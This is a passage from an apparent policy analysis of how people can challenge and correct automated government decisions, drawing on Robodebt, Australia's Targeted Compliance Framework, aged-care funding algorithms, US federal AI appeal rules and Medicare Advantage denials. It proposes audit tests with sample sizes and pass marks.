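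The judges set aside the rule, at least for now, which no nurse could have done. But they did not hold that a nurse must be able to override an algorithm. An agency that loses on these grounds can announce the same method properly and adopt it again, so the ruling does little for people who want a human to have the final say. The argument would be harder to make in Australia, where the Aged Care Rules contain most of the criteria. The regression equations might be more open to challenge, since the Rules leave them out.

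### Testing whether anyone can change a wrong result

Testers can find out what a review route can fix by planting a case in which every input is correct but the result is plainly wrong. If an input were false, a reviewer could simply correct it, and the test would not show whether anyone could override the result.

For the IAT, the case might be a woman with a fast-moving neurological disease who can still walk and dress herself on the day of the assessment, but will probably need help with both within weeks. The disease should not be motor neurone disease, because that has a special pathway, which would make the whole system look more flexible than it is. Five clinicians from outside the agency should first read the case separately, and at least four should agree that the result is clearly unsuitable, because otherwise the case may only show that professionals disagree.

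The testers put the case into a training copy of the software and ask people in every role on the route, from the assessor to the department's reviewers, to correct the result. They record whether each person changed an input, replaced the output or passed the case on, and whether the software saved the new result. Anyone who gets a better result by changing a true answer fails the test. Separately, the agency's lawyers state in writing which provision, if any, gives each role the power to make the change.

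Either the law or the software can stop a reviewer from changing a result, even when the other allows it. When the IAT began, the software accepted an override that the department considered unlawful. The law may also let an official choose a different result when the software has no field for entering it. An agency needs to know which problem it has, because new legislation would solve the first and a software update would solve the second.

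This test needs far fewer cases than a test of a phone line because it is meant to establish whether a power exists, not how often something happens. One lawful change that the software saves proves that the power exists. A failure is harder to interpret, since the reviewer may have the power and not know it. Testing ten people in each role would help to show whether reviewers lack the power or are unaware of it. If the lawyers confirm the power but only two of the ten use it, the agency should look at its training and at whether staff fear the consequences of using it. Some reviewers may also trust the software too much, which requires a different test.

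Testers should also mix in cases with a wrong input, which reviewers should fix, and cases with a correct result, which they should leave alone. Without these cases, a reviewer who raised everyone's funding would get a perfect score.

Under the department's reading of its rules, the woman's case would have failed at every stage in the summer of 2026. The assessor could have referred it and the department could have checked the answers, but neither could have replaced the result.

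### The case against a free override

The department has good reasons to worry about letting assessors choose any level. It wants people with similar needs to get similar funding, wherever they live and whoever assesses them. Assessors differ in how generous they are, and some may respond more to a confident family that argues than to a person who lives alone and doesn't complain. Anderson's findings give this concern some support. An override based on clinical judgement needs a qualified clinician, and according to UA.News, Anderson found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications.

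Overrides would also cost money, because few people would ask for a lower level. If assessors raised 5% of 200,000 results a year by one level, and each level were worth an extra $10,000 a year, the first year's overrides would cost $100 million a year for as long as those people stayed on their packages. The next year's overrides would add to that. The cost is small compared with an aged care budget of $44 billion.

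Priority is a harder problem than funding. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, according to HeadTopics. If the number of places stays the same, moving one person up the queue means a longer wait for others whom the assessor will never meet.

These arguments support controlling overrides more than banning them. Under Anderson's proposal, the delegate could override a result only after finding it clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. An agency could also require a written reason, which is already requested in the IAT, and a second clinician's agreement before a large increase. It could publish override rates for each assessment organisation to show which ones are unusually generous or strict. For priority overrides, it could reserve a small share of places for urgent cases, which would cap the delay for everyone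 else.

An audit would show whether overrides improve results. The agency could draw 200 overrides at random and give independent clinicians each file with the algorithm's level and the assessor's level, without revealing which is which. If the clinicians prefer the assessor's level in 150 cases (75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 80%), the overrides are clearly improving results. If they prefer it in about 100, the overrides are no better than the algorithm's levels, and the agency has grounds to restrict them. The clinicians should also review a random sample of results that nobody overrode, because the first sample leaves out assessors who never override.

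Recorded overrides would also help the agency find faults in the algorithm. If assessors in different regions keep raising the priority of people with the same disease, the rule is probably wrong for that disease, and the agency can change it for everyone. The department says it monitors the algorithm's results and welcomes feedback. But it told assessors to accept the funding levels they disagreed with, so its records of those levels will not show where they disagreed.

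## Whether a successful challenge is carried out and helps others

When a reviewer changes a result, someone still has to enter the new decision in the system that makes the payments, pay the arrears and stop any debt collection. The next automated run must also not overwrite the correction. If the software or its rules caused the error, the agency then has to find everyone else the error harmed, including people who never complained.

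### Making a correction last

Benefit systems often recalculate entitlements when new data arrives, so a reviewer who cancels a mistaken debt also needs to correct the record that caused it. Suppose a woman's employer changes its name and the software counts her job as two. It calculates that she earned twice what she reported and creates a debt. A reviewer cancels the debt and refunds her but leaves both job records in place. The next data match produces the same debt, and she has to challenge it again, with a new deadline and perhaps a different reviewer.

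Correcting one record can also fail to update another that depends on it. This happened in Australia under the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), the rules and software that penalise unemployed people who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. Someone who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit, and enough demerits can put them in a "penalty zone", where each further failure costs them money. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) lists a fault that kept people in the penalty zone after a demerit was removed from their record. It affected 73 people and led to 99 wrongful penalties.

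The employment department had introduced this fault while fixing two earlier ones, which had kept people in the penalty zone for too long. It had known about the first of those two since April 2020 and released the fixes in August and September 2023.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how people can win reviews while the fault that harmed them continues to harm others. The government began the scheme as a pilot in 2015 to recover supposed benefit overpayments dating back to 2010-11. The software compared the fortnightly income people had reported to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, with their yearly earnings in tax office records. If a person did not supply fortnightly figures, the software spread the yearly total evenly across the year, a method called income averaging.

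Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or $26,000, and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, truthfully reports no income for the other 13 fortnights, and receives a benefit of $550 in each. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 (an invented rule, for simplicity), the software cuts her entitlement to $100 a fortnight. It then calculates a debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850, although she owes nothing.

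Averaging is accurate for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, but people often claim unemployment benefits because their earnings have changed. The law required the department to use a person's actual earnings in each fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, concluded that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

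### Challenging a Robodebt debt

A witness quoted in *Communicating with Centrelink*, a chapter of an Australian Senate inquiry report, said the first version of the letter told people to go online and "confirm" their tax information. The woman in the example would have seen that her yearly total was correct and confirmed it, and the software would then have averaged it. Others never got the letter because it went to an old address. The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare advocacy body, estimated that more than 6,500 people first heard about their debt from a debt collector.

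According to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the letters did not explain how the debt had arisen, and for some periods they gave no contact number. Schneider works for Economic Justice Australia, which campaigned against the scheme, but her account draws on evidence given to the Royal Commission. People often could not settle the matter by phone or at a Centrelink office. The short-term staff the department had hired to handle the extra enquiries lacked the knowledge to deal with them.

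To disprove a debt, people often needed payslips or bank statements from several years earlier. The department could have required employers or banks to produce these records, and before the scheme its own staff had checked discrepancies with employers. The Commission heard evidence that Centrelink refused to review debts without the documents. Some people borrowed money or drew on their retirement savings to pay.

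### Why tribunal wins did not stop the scheme

Some people took their case to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the department's decision with its own. Schneider reports that the tribunal's first tier struck down the use of income averaging in many cases. The government still kept the scheme going until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

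A tribunal like this can cancel one person's debt, but it does not order the agency to stop using the method on everyone else. An agency that loses can comply in that case, avoid an appeal that might produce a more authoritative ruling, and keep sending the same letters to other people.

The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Commission made several recommendations to prevent officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions again. One was a system for identifying cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and alerting the department to them. Another was that the tribunal publish social security decisions that could affect policy. Publication would also let claimants show a reviewer that someone else had already won on the same point.

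One loss may not justify changing a national programme, because tribunal members sometimes disagree and a person may win on evidence the agency never saw. These reasons are weaker when the agency repeatedly loses on the same legal point. If it still believes it is right, it can appeal to get a firmer ruling and stop using the disputed method in the meantime.

The people who won could get a human to correct their debt, and the review route was reachable for those who won early enough. Their wins did not help people who paid without complaining. In its preface, quoted in the Australian banking regulator's summary, *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (APRA, 2024), the Commission criticises the tribunal, the Information Commissioner's office, the government's legal services office and the Commonwealth Ombudsman for failing to hinder the scheme. The ombudsman's later reports on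 automated decisions are much more critical of the agencies.

About four in five of the scheme's reviews came after the beginning of 2017, when, according to the Commission, its faults were already apparent. The department carried out 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the versions that followed, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). These are counts of reviews of people's income records, not of false debts, so they show the scheme's scale but not its error rate.

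In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt it had based wholly or partly on averaging. This probably included some debts for genuine overpayments, but it spared people the need to find old payslips. The settlement was worth $1.8 billion, though Schneider writes that most class members received only nominal payments, reflecting what they had repaid and the interest they had lost. Many others did not qualify to join.

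### What happened to recommendation 17

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions (Recommendation 17). Under it, people would have a clear path to review, agencies would explain in plain language how they used automation, and independent experts could examine the published rules and algorithms. The Commission also wanted a body to monitor automated decision-making, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

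A review path and a clear explanation mostly help people who challenge a decision. Published rules could let an outsider find a fault that no claimant has noticed. A monitoring body with access to review results could also see when many people were winning on the same ground.

In November 2023 the government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle, and committed to developing the legal framework. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on the framework, and the government assigned it to the Attorney-General in July 2026. In the meantime, agencies had to apply the Commission's recommendations on their own initiative, and the aged-care department had not fully done so.

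Waiting for the general framework also delayed a narrower one. In 2022 Parliament required the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) to make a Digital Protections Framework for employment services. It had to cover natural justice, human rights, freedom from bias, transparency, privacy and accessibility. DEWR drafted the framework, then postponed it after the Robodebt report so that it would match the Attorney-General's work.

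The ombudsman accepted that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) wanted to be consistent, but pointed out that it could have made the framework and revised it later. DEWR consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in late October, according to its *Assuring integrity targeted compliance framework*. By then, more than four years had passed since Parliament imposed the duty.

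### Unlawful cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework

DEWR also runs the TCF, together with the benefits agency, Services Australia. Before April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone in the penalty zone who had persistently failed to meet the requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament changed the wording from "must" to "may", which let officials decide that a cancellation was inappropriate even if the person had no reasonable excuse, for instance if they missed a morning appointment but came in later that day.

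The software did not change. After a third failure in the penalty zone, a Services Australia official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that the person had none, the software cancelled the payment immediately, without anyone considering whether cancellation was appropriate. The person lost four weeks' income and had to apply again.

Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024 this led to 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but about 16% of people using the employment service.

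DEWR had told Services Australia that the amendment was meant to support existing practice, not change it. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said discussing it was "critically important". After a meeting in April 2021, Services Australia raised no further concerns. Within DEWR, the policy team assumed the lawyers understood how the software worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the amendment.

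The agencies' quality checks did not catch the fault. DEWR tested its software against the department's own business rules, but software can pass such a test even when the rules are out of date. The ombudsman found no assurance that DEWR also tested the software against the law. Services Australia did check whether decisions had support in legislation, but its staff assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful.

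An individual review would probably have missed the fault too. A person whose payment had stopped would argue that they had a good excuse, and the reviewer would consider that excuse. They could have raised the fault only if they knew that officials had discretion. The ombudsman found that Services Australia's letters did not explain penalty decisions well enough. In September 2023, outside lawyers noticed the fault while advising DEWR on another matter.

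| What happened | Date | Time since the lawyers' warning |
|---|---|---|
| DEWR received draft legal advice | March 2024 | About 6 months |
| DEWR paused these cancellations | 4 July 2024 | Almost 10 months |
| DEWR briefed the ombudsman | 27 November 2024 | About 14 months |
| DEWR's secretary told a Senate committee that 964 people might be affected | 26 February 2025 | About 17 months |
| DEWR began contacting those people | 5 June 2025 | About 21 months |
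| Services Australia had repaid 604 people | 1 December 2025 | About 27 months |

The ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused cancellations at the first warning, but he had no doubt that it knew enough to act once it had the draft advice in March 2024. If the cancellations came at a steady rate, roughly 350 of the 985 happened after the lawyers' warning. Four weeks' benefits for that many people would have cost about $500,000, so an immediate pause would have been cheap even if the lawyers had turned out to be wrong. The larger drawback might have been that some people took their obligations less seriously.

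The pause also covered only one cancellation power. Another 45 people lost payments automatically under a separate provision, which DEWR did not pause until 24 September 2024. In February 2025 Services Australia was still warning people that their next failure might lead to cancellation, though the July pause had ruled this out.

### Tracing and repaying people

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) could trace the 964 people because it had a record of every cancellation under this provision. It reviewed all their cases without waiting for complaints. Its *Standard Operating Procedures Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration* explains that ordinary social security law offered no practical remedy because it limits arrears. DEWR therefore used a separate compensation scheme for people harmed by administrative mistakes.

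Reviewing officers read each person's file and asked whether an official who had considered the person's circumstances would probably have kept the payment going. They took account of problems such as homelessness, illness and family violence, even if the original official had not known about them. If so, the person received four weeks' benefits, and if not, DEWR invited them to send more information.

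By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases. It had repaid 604 people a total of $872,964, an average of about $1,445, or close to four weeks of the standard benefit. If each recommendation covered one person, another 313 people had not qualified on the first review. Only 54 people had sent information for a second review.

DEWR's approach makes some sense, because a person whose payment an official would have lawfully cancelled anyway is no worse off financially. But it required staff to guess, up to three years later, how an official would have used a discretion that nobody had used. The ombudsman objected that the payment had still been cut off unlawfully, and he found the process neither fair nor reasonable. People who wanted compensation for late fees, borrowing or other losses had to make a separate claim. The first letter did not give the date of or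 reasons for the cancellation, and the letter announcing compensation did not give the amount. DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it.

A much larger group is now waiting for compensation. Since December 2020 the software had been cancelling payments about two days too early when people did not reconnect with the service. The law allowed them four weeks from the notice telling them to reconnect, but the software counted 28 days from an earlier notice. The ombudsman cites a Guardian report of an analysis that found more than 300,000 people had payments illegally cancelled.

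The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is using its records to find the people most likely to qualify for compensation and emailing them invitations to apply, in batches from October 2026, according to its *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*. Others can apply without an invitation. A written statement will usually be enough for someone claiming the lost benefit, but anyone seeking more than $250 for other losses needs evidence. The department aims to decide claims within 90 days.

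The department has reason to look at individual circumstances. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), it noted that some people had found work or moved to another payment, so they may have lost nothing. It has also made small claims fairly easy. But anyone who misses the email may get nothing, just as people missed the Robodebt letters. The ombudsman had suggested that agencies consider large-scale repayment as well as case-by-case claims. The department could pay people automatically where its records show they had no other income after the cancellation, and ask for applications only in unclear cases.

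On 26 October 2026, the same month the invitations began, the department resumed cancelling payments under the reconnection rule. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan, the head of DEWR, had made this conditional on successful system testing. Duggan expected the power used for the 985 unlawful cancellations to return in early 2027, with human decision-makers considering each person's circumstances. The department was therefore ready to use the corrected software before it had compensated the people harmed by the old version.

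### Testing whether a win takes effect

An agency can test this last step by following up on reviews that people have won. Testers randomly select 200 that were decided eight to twelve weeks earlier, as long as the automated system has run at least once since then. If some data matches run only once a year, testers check the same cases again after the next match.

For each case, testers compare the reviewer's decision with the current record. They also ask the person whether the money arrived, since the agency may have recorded a payment to an account the person has closed. Testers then check whether debt collection has stopped and whether other records, such as a penalty status, have changed. A case fails if any part of the correction is missing or the original error has come back.

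If all 200 cases pass, the agency can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1.5%. If six fail, the observed rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. The agency should investigate any error that returns, even if the overall rate is low, because the same automated run may be undoing other people's corrections.

Software testers can look for this problem before a release by correcting a case in a copy of the system, running the next few cycles and checking that the correction remains in place. For the TCF, they would remove one demerit from someone with just enough to be in the penalty zone and check whether the person leaves the zone. This test should have caught the fault behind the 99 wrongful penalties.

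### Testing whether anyone else benefits

An agency has to know why it lost each review before it can find people who were affected by the same error but never complained. Two people should read every reversal separately and record whether the cause was a wrong fact about the person, an official's judgement or a fault in the system. They should not rely on a label such as "new evidence". When someone disproved a Robodebt debt with payslips, the evidence was new to the department, but the error came from averaging the person's income.

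For each system fault, staff write down the facts that would produce the same mistake and search every decision for them. For Robodebt, they would search for debts calculated by spreading a yearly income total evenly over the fortnights. Suppose the search finds 4,000 cases, and staff closely read 100 of them, chosen at random, and find that 80 were wrong. The agency should then expect about 3,200 wrong decisions among the 4,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 2,800 to 3,500. It should also read a sample of the cases the search left out, in case the description of the fault was too narrow.

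The agency then tracks everyone affected, not just the people who reply. If 3,200 people are owed money, 1,000 apply and 900 are paid, a report covering only applications would show a 90% success rate, although only 28% of those owed money have been paid.

It should also record four dates: the first reversal or credible warning, the day the fault stopped harming new people, the day the agency had identified everyone affected, and the day the last of them received a remedy. Agencies should count from the warning if it came before the first reversal, as it did with the TCF cancellations. The time to the second date shows how long the agency let the harm continue. The times to the third and fourth show how long people waited for a remedy, which a report covering only the software repair would omit.

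A sensible target is for the agency to suspend the disputed action within 30 days of a credible warning, unless a senior official gives written reasons for continuing. The agency can resume the action if the warning proves wrong. If a fault affects only a few decisions, the agency could instead keep the system running and have a human review those cases first. Either way, other people with the same facts would not each have to bring a challenge while the agency decides whether the first person was right.

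## Testing the whole route from start to finish

An agency can test each step of its review route separately and still not know how many of its wrong decisions it corrects. To find out, an auditor has to combine the results for all five steps, or send cases through the whole route and count how many are corrected.

### How the five steps combine

The share of wrong decisions that an agency puts right is

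C = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Here p₁ is the share of people with a wrong decision who learn of it and how to challenge it, and p₂ is the share of those people who reach someone who can take up the challenge. Then p₃ is the share of those challenges that the agency accepts and decides in time, p₄ is the share of those in which the reviewer corrects the result, and p₅ is the share of corrections that the agency carries out.

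Suppose the five rates are 0.8, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, which multiply to about 0.15. Of 10,000 people with a wrong decision, 8,000 understand the notice, 4,000 get through, 2,800 have their challenge decided in time, 1,680 win and 1,512 see the correction carried out. The agency could truthfully report that its reviewers overturn 60% of the wrong decisions they see, although about 85% of all its wrong decisions remain uncorrected.

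An agency can also use the formula to decide what to fix. In this example, the number of corrections would rise from 1,512 to 2,520 if reviewers caught every error, or to 3,024 if instead every caller got through on the phone line.

The rate for each step must cover only people with a wrong decision who got past the step before. If 70% of all callers get through on the phone line but only 50% of these people do, perhaps because their problems take longer to explain, an auditor who used the 70% would calculate an overall rate of 21% instead of 15%. With 200 cases for each step, sampling error would give the 15% a 95% interval of about 12% to 19%.

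### What each test can prove

The easiest test is a document check, in which an auditor reads the law, the letters, the staff instructions and the agency's public statements. It can prove that part of the route is missing. If no provision lets anyone change a result, as with Australia's aged-care funding levels, the auditor can fail the route from the documents alone. But a written right to review is very weak evidence that people can use it. Missouri's rules gave every food stamp applicant an interview, but many applicants couldn't get through by phone to complete one.

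Case records are better evidence because they describe what happened to people. An auditor can follow a month's unfavourable decisions to their end, as described earlier, to see where challenges stop. But the records leave out anyone who tried and failed to complain, and the auditor has to rely on the agency's labels, such as "withdrawn" or "redirected".

An auditor can use test contacts, the trial calls and messages described earlier, instead of depending on those labels. Test contacts can prove that a caller reaches a person who can act, but not what happens after that.

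In a seeded case, the auditor sets up an invented person with a known error on file and lets the software issue the wrong decision. A tester then receives the notice and tries to get the decision corrected. The auditor counts the case as a success only if the correct payment arrives in time, so the test measures C directly.

The tester should get the invented person's payslips and tenancy agreement but not be told what the error is, because real people have to find it themselves. The result will probably still be too favourable, because testers know that something may be wrong and aren't ill or about to lose their home. Seeded cases also cannot show how many real decisions are wrong, since the auditor chose the errors.

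To find out how many wrong decisions never reached human review, the auditor needs random re-review, in which a person freshly examines a random sample of decisions, including those nobody challenged. None of the other four tests can show this. Random re-review doesn't show why the people affected didn't challenge the decisions, so it works best alongside the other tests.

### The appeal question in the US federal AI inventory

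The US government requires federal agencies that use AI to report information about appeals. The requirements come from the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House memorandum known as M-25-21. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, a person's rights, safety or access to services.

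Agencies using high-impact AI must offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". They may extend an existing appeals process, and they should avoid burdening people unnecessarily. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put this and the other safeguards in place or stop using the AI.

A system can fall outside these rules in several ways. The memo does not count software as AI if it follows only human-written rules, so a federal version of Florida's Medicaid software would not be covered. Small, short pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by explaining in writing why meeting it would increase overall risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so anyone refused a review would need to rely on some other law.

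Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies answer a multiple-choice question about whether an established appeal process exists. They do not have to report how many people appealed, how long they waited or how many won. An agency could therefore truthfully answer yes even if most callers could not get through on its phone line.

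Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). They classed 445 of these, about 12%, as high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial register built from the government's data file, counts the answers to the appeal question for those 445 uses:

| Answer | High-impact uses | Share |
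|---|---|---|
| Appeal process established | 16 | 4% |
| In progress | 78 | 18% |
| Not applicable | 34 | 8% |
| Not stated | 317 | 71% |

Among the 128 high-impact uses with an answer, one in eight had an established appeal process. The 4% figure is lower because it counts every blank among the 445 uses as a "no", even though some of those uses are not fully deployed and agencies don't have to answer for them. Some uses without a process may not need one. The Department of Labor's only high-impact use, for example, is a tool that removes personal information.

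The comparison in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) is fairer because it includes only deployed high-impact uses. More than 85% of them lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That figure covers all the safeguards, so the share with no answer about appeals could be lower.

### What the April 2026 deadline produced

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened after its reporters contacted 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has the most high-impact uses, filled in the safeguard questions for 90 deployed uses and moved another four back to development or retired them. The State Department retired one use and reported some safeguards for its other two, but gave no information about appeals for either. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one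 high-impact use had proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed the monitoring plan as unfinished and the independent review as not done.

Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But reclassification also removed the duty to offer an appeal, and an outsider cannot check the decisions from the inventory alone.

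This has happened on a larger scale. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies listed 110 AI uses that were presumed high-impact but that the agencies judged not to be. Brookings also found 32 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 and downgraded in 2025, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that this test was "extremely narrow". An agency can argue that an official makes the final decision even if that official nearly always accepts the AI's recommendation.

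Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not class the tool as high-impact. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted updated inventories when FedScoop published its article. Justice and Homeland Security together account for 169 of the 445 high-impact uses. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. The departments without updates may still have had appeal processes, and the forms other departments completed do not prove that anyone can use an appeal process there.

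### What Australian agencies publish about automation

In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner searched the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. It was checking whether a member of the public could find out, with fairly simple searches, if an agency was using automation. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reports that four agencies (17%) disclosed that they were, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy or guidelines on automated decisions.

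The 17% is the share of the 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions that disclosed doing so. The office did not ask the agencies whether they used that authority, so the disclosure rate among those that did is unknown. Four agencies disclosed automating decisions, and the office found outside evidence that two more were probably doing so. The rate would be 67% if only those six automate decisions and 17% if all 23 do.

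The lack of published policies is stronger evidence of a problem, because even the four agencies that said they automate decisions had not published one. Those four were also unclear about how they automate. Still, a website search cannot show whether people learn about decisions in their own cases. Whether or not an agency publishes a policy, its letters may explain individual decisions well or badly.

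The office recommended that agencies publish a list of the decisions they automate. An auditor would need this list first, because drawing a fair sample of decisions requires knowing which ones the software makes. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law must also disclose in their privacy policies when software makes, or substantially shapes, decisions that significantly affect people, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

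### Why appeal figures cannot replace a test

A low number of appeals does not show that people are satisfied, a low reversal rate does not prove that decisions are accurate, and a high one does not prove that appeals work. Agencies often make the first claim and may make the others. Two invented agencies illustrate the problem. Both make 100,000 unfavourable decisions a year and publish identical appeal figures.

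| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| Decisions reversed on review | 1,680 | 1,680 |
| Reversal rate | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong decisions in total | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong decisions that nobody reviewed | 7,200 | 320 |
| Share of wrong decisions reversed | 17% | 84% |

Agency A is the example from the formula, with 1,400 correct decisions added to the 2,800 wrong ones that reached a reviewer. The public would see only the first three rows, so it could not tell the agencies apart.

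The same problem arises with real figures from the United States. Medicare Advantage is a version of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, that private insurers run with government money. The insurers often require a doctor to get approval, called prior authorisation, before treating a patient. Private insurers make these decisions using both staff and software, so the figures do not measure how well automated government decisions work. They are useful here because they include both denials and appeals.

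KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (roughly 470,000), and the insurers changed 80.7% of those decisions (roughly 380,000). Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials. If only one in ten of those was wrong, about 360,000 wrong denials stood, almost as many as the insurers changed on appeal.

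KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. These figures leave out urgent requests and cover only the largest insurers, so they are not directly comparable with the 2024 figures, and the apparent fall in successful appeals may not be real. The new reporting rules also let insurers publish percentages without the underlying counts, so a reported success rate of 0% could mean that an insurer rejected every appeal or received none.

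A high reversal rate may mean that the original decisions were poor, or that doctors sent missing documents with their appeals. Medicare Advantage insurers may also be more willing to reverse a denial because any appeal they reject goes automatically to an independent reviewer. A low rate may mean that the original decisions were good, or that reviewers are reluctant to disagree with them.

Reversal rates can also differ greatly within one programme. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Insurers overturned 95% of the denials that people appealed. The reversal rate was 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to a companion study reported by MedCity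 News (2026).

The 95% reversal rate covers only the denials that patients appealed, which were 18% of the nursing facility denials. For every 100 denials, insurers overturned about 17 and never reconsidered 82 on appeal. The inspector general said the high reversal rate raised concerns about the denials nobody had appealed.

### Finding the wrong decisions nobody challenged

The same watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, had already shown how to investigate such denials. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), it drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Health care coding experts read every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them. The reviewers concluded that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage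 rules, so ordinary Medicare would probably have approved them.

*Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (ThinkAdvisor, 2022) reports 33 such denials in a sample of 247 cases. A simple random sample would give a 95% interval of about 10% to 18%, but the watchdog sampled different groups of denials separately, which would change the interval somewhat. Common Dreams (2022) reports 12,273 denials in total that week, so about 1,600 were probably wrong.

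Insurers corrected few of their wrong denials. Advisory Board (2022) reports that insurers had reversed about 3% of the prior authorisation denials. If this is a share of all the denials in the sample, and every reversal corrected a wrong denial, insurers had corrected about a quarter of the wrong ones.

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the report misleading because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. Insurers denied 1.5 million requests that year. If the 13% also applied to those denials, about 195,000 were wrong, or well under 1% of all requests. That share measures how often insurers made mistakes, but not whether patients could get them corrected. Insurers overturned 86,193 denials on appeal in 2018, so appeals corrected at most 44% of the wrong denials.

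The result of a re-review depends on what counts as a wrong decision. Some insurers had applied their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. The watchdog treated these denials as wrong under Medicare's rules, but acknowledged that official guidance was unclear on whether insurers could use such criteria. An auditor should therefore choose the standard before opening any files. Two people should examine each case separately, as in the earlier file checks, and a third should settle disagreements.

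Because the file may be wrong, the reviewers should contact the person and check the main facts. They should also record whether the agency could have known the truth at the time, because a decision can be reasonable on the evidence the agency had and still deprive someone of money they were entitled to.

At each of the two invented agencies, the auditor would draw 600 of the 95,800 decisions that nobody reviewed. At Agency A, about 45 of the 600 (7.5%) would be wrong. The auditor could then estimate that 7,200 of the 95,800 were wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 5,400 to 9,500. At Agency B, about two of the 600 would be wrong. The auditor would also re-examine 200 decisions at each agency that reviewers had upheld. About 89 of these would be wrong at Agency A and none at Agency B. Adding these estimates to the errors already reversed gives an estimate of the total number of wrong decisions,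 which neither agency could have calculated from its appeal figures.

### A test plan for an auditor

The following plan suits a programme with about 100,000 unfavourable decisions a year. The sample sizes and pass marks are suggestions.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | All letter templates, appeal rules and staff instructions in use | For every type of result, someone on the route has the legal power to change it |
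| Case records | All unfavourable decisions from three months, followed until every challenge closes | In 95% of challenges, the decision comes before the person loses anything, or payments continue |
| Test contacts | 360 | 90% reach someone who can act |
| Seeded cases | 200 with an error and 50 without | At least 120 of the 200 corrected in time, and no more than 5 of the 50 changed |
| Re-review of decisions nobody reviewed | 600 | No more than 6 wrong |
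| Re-review of decisions that reviewers upheld | 200 | No more than 10 wrong |

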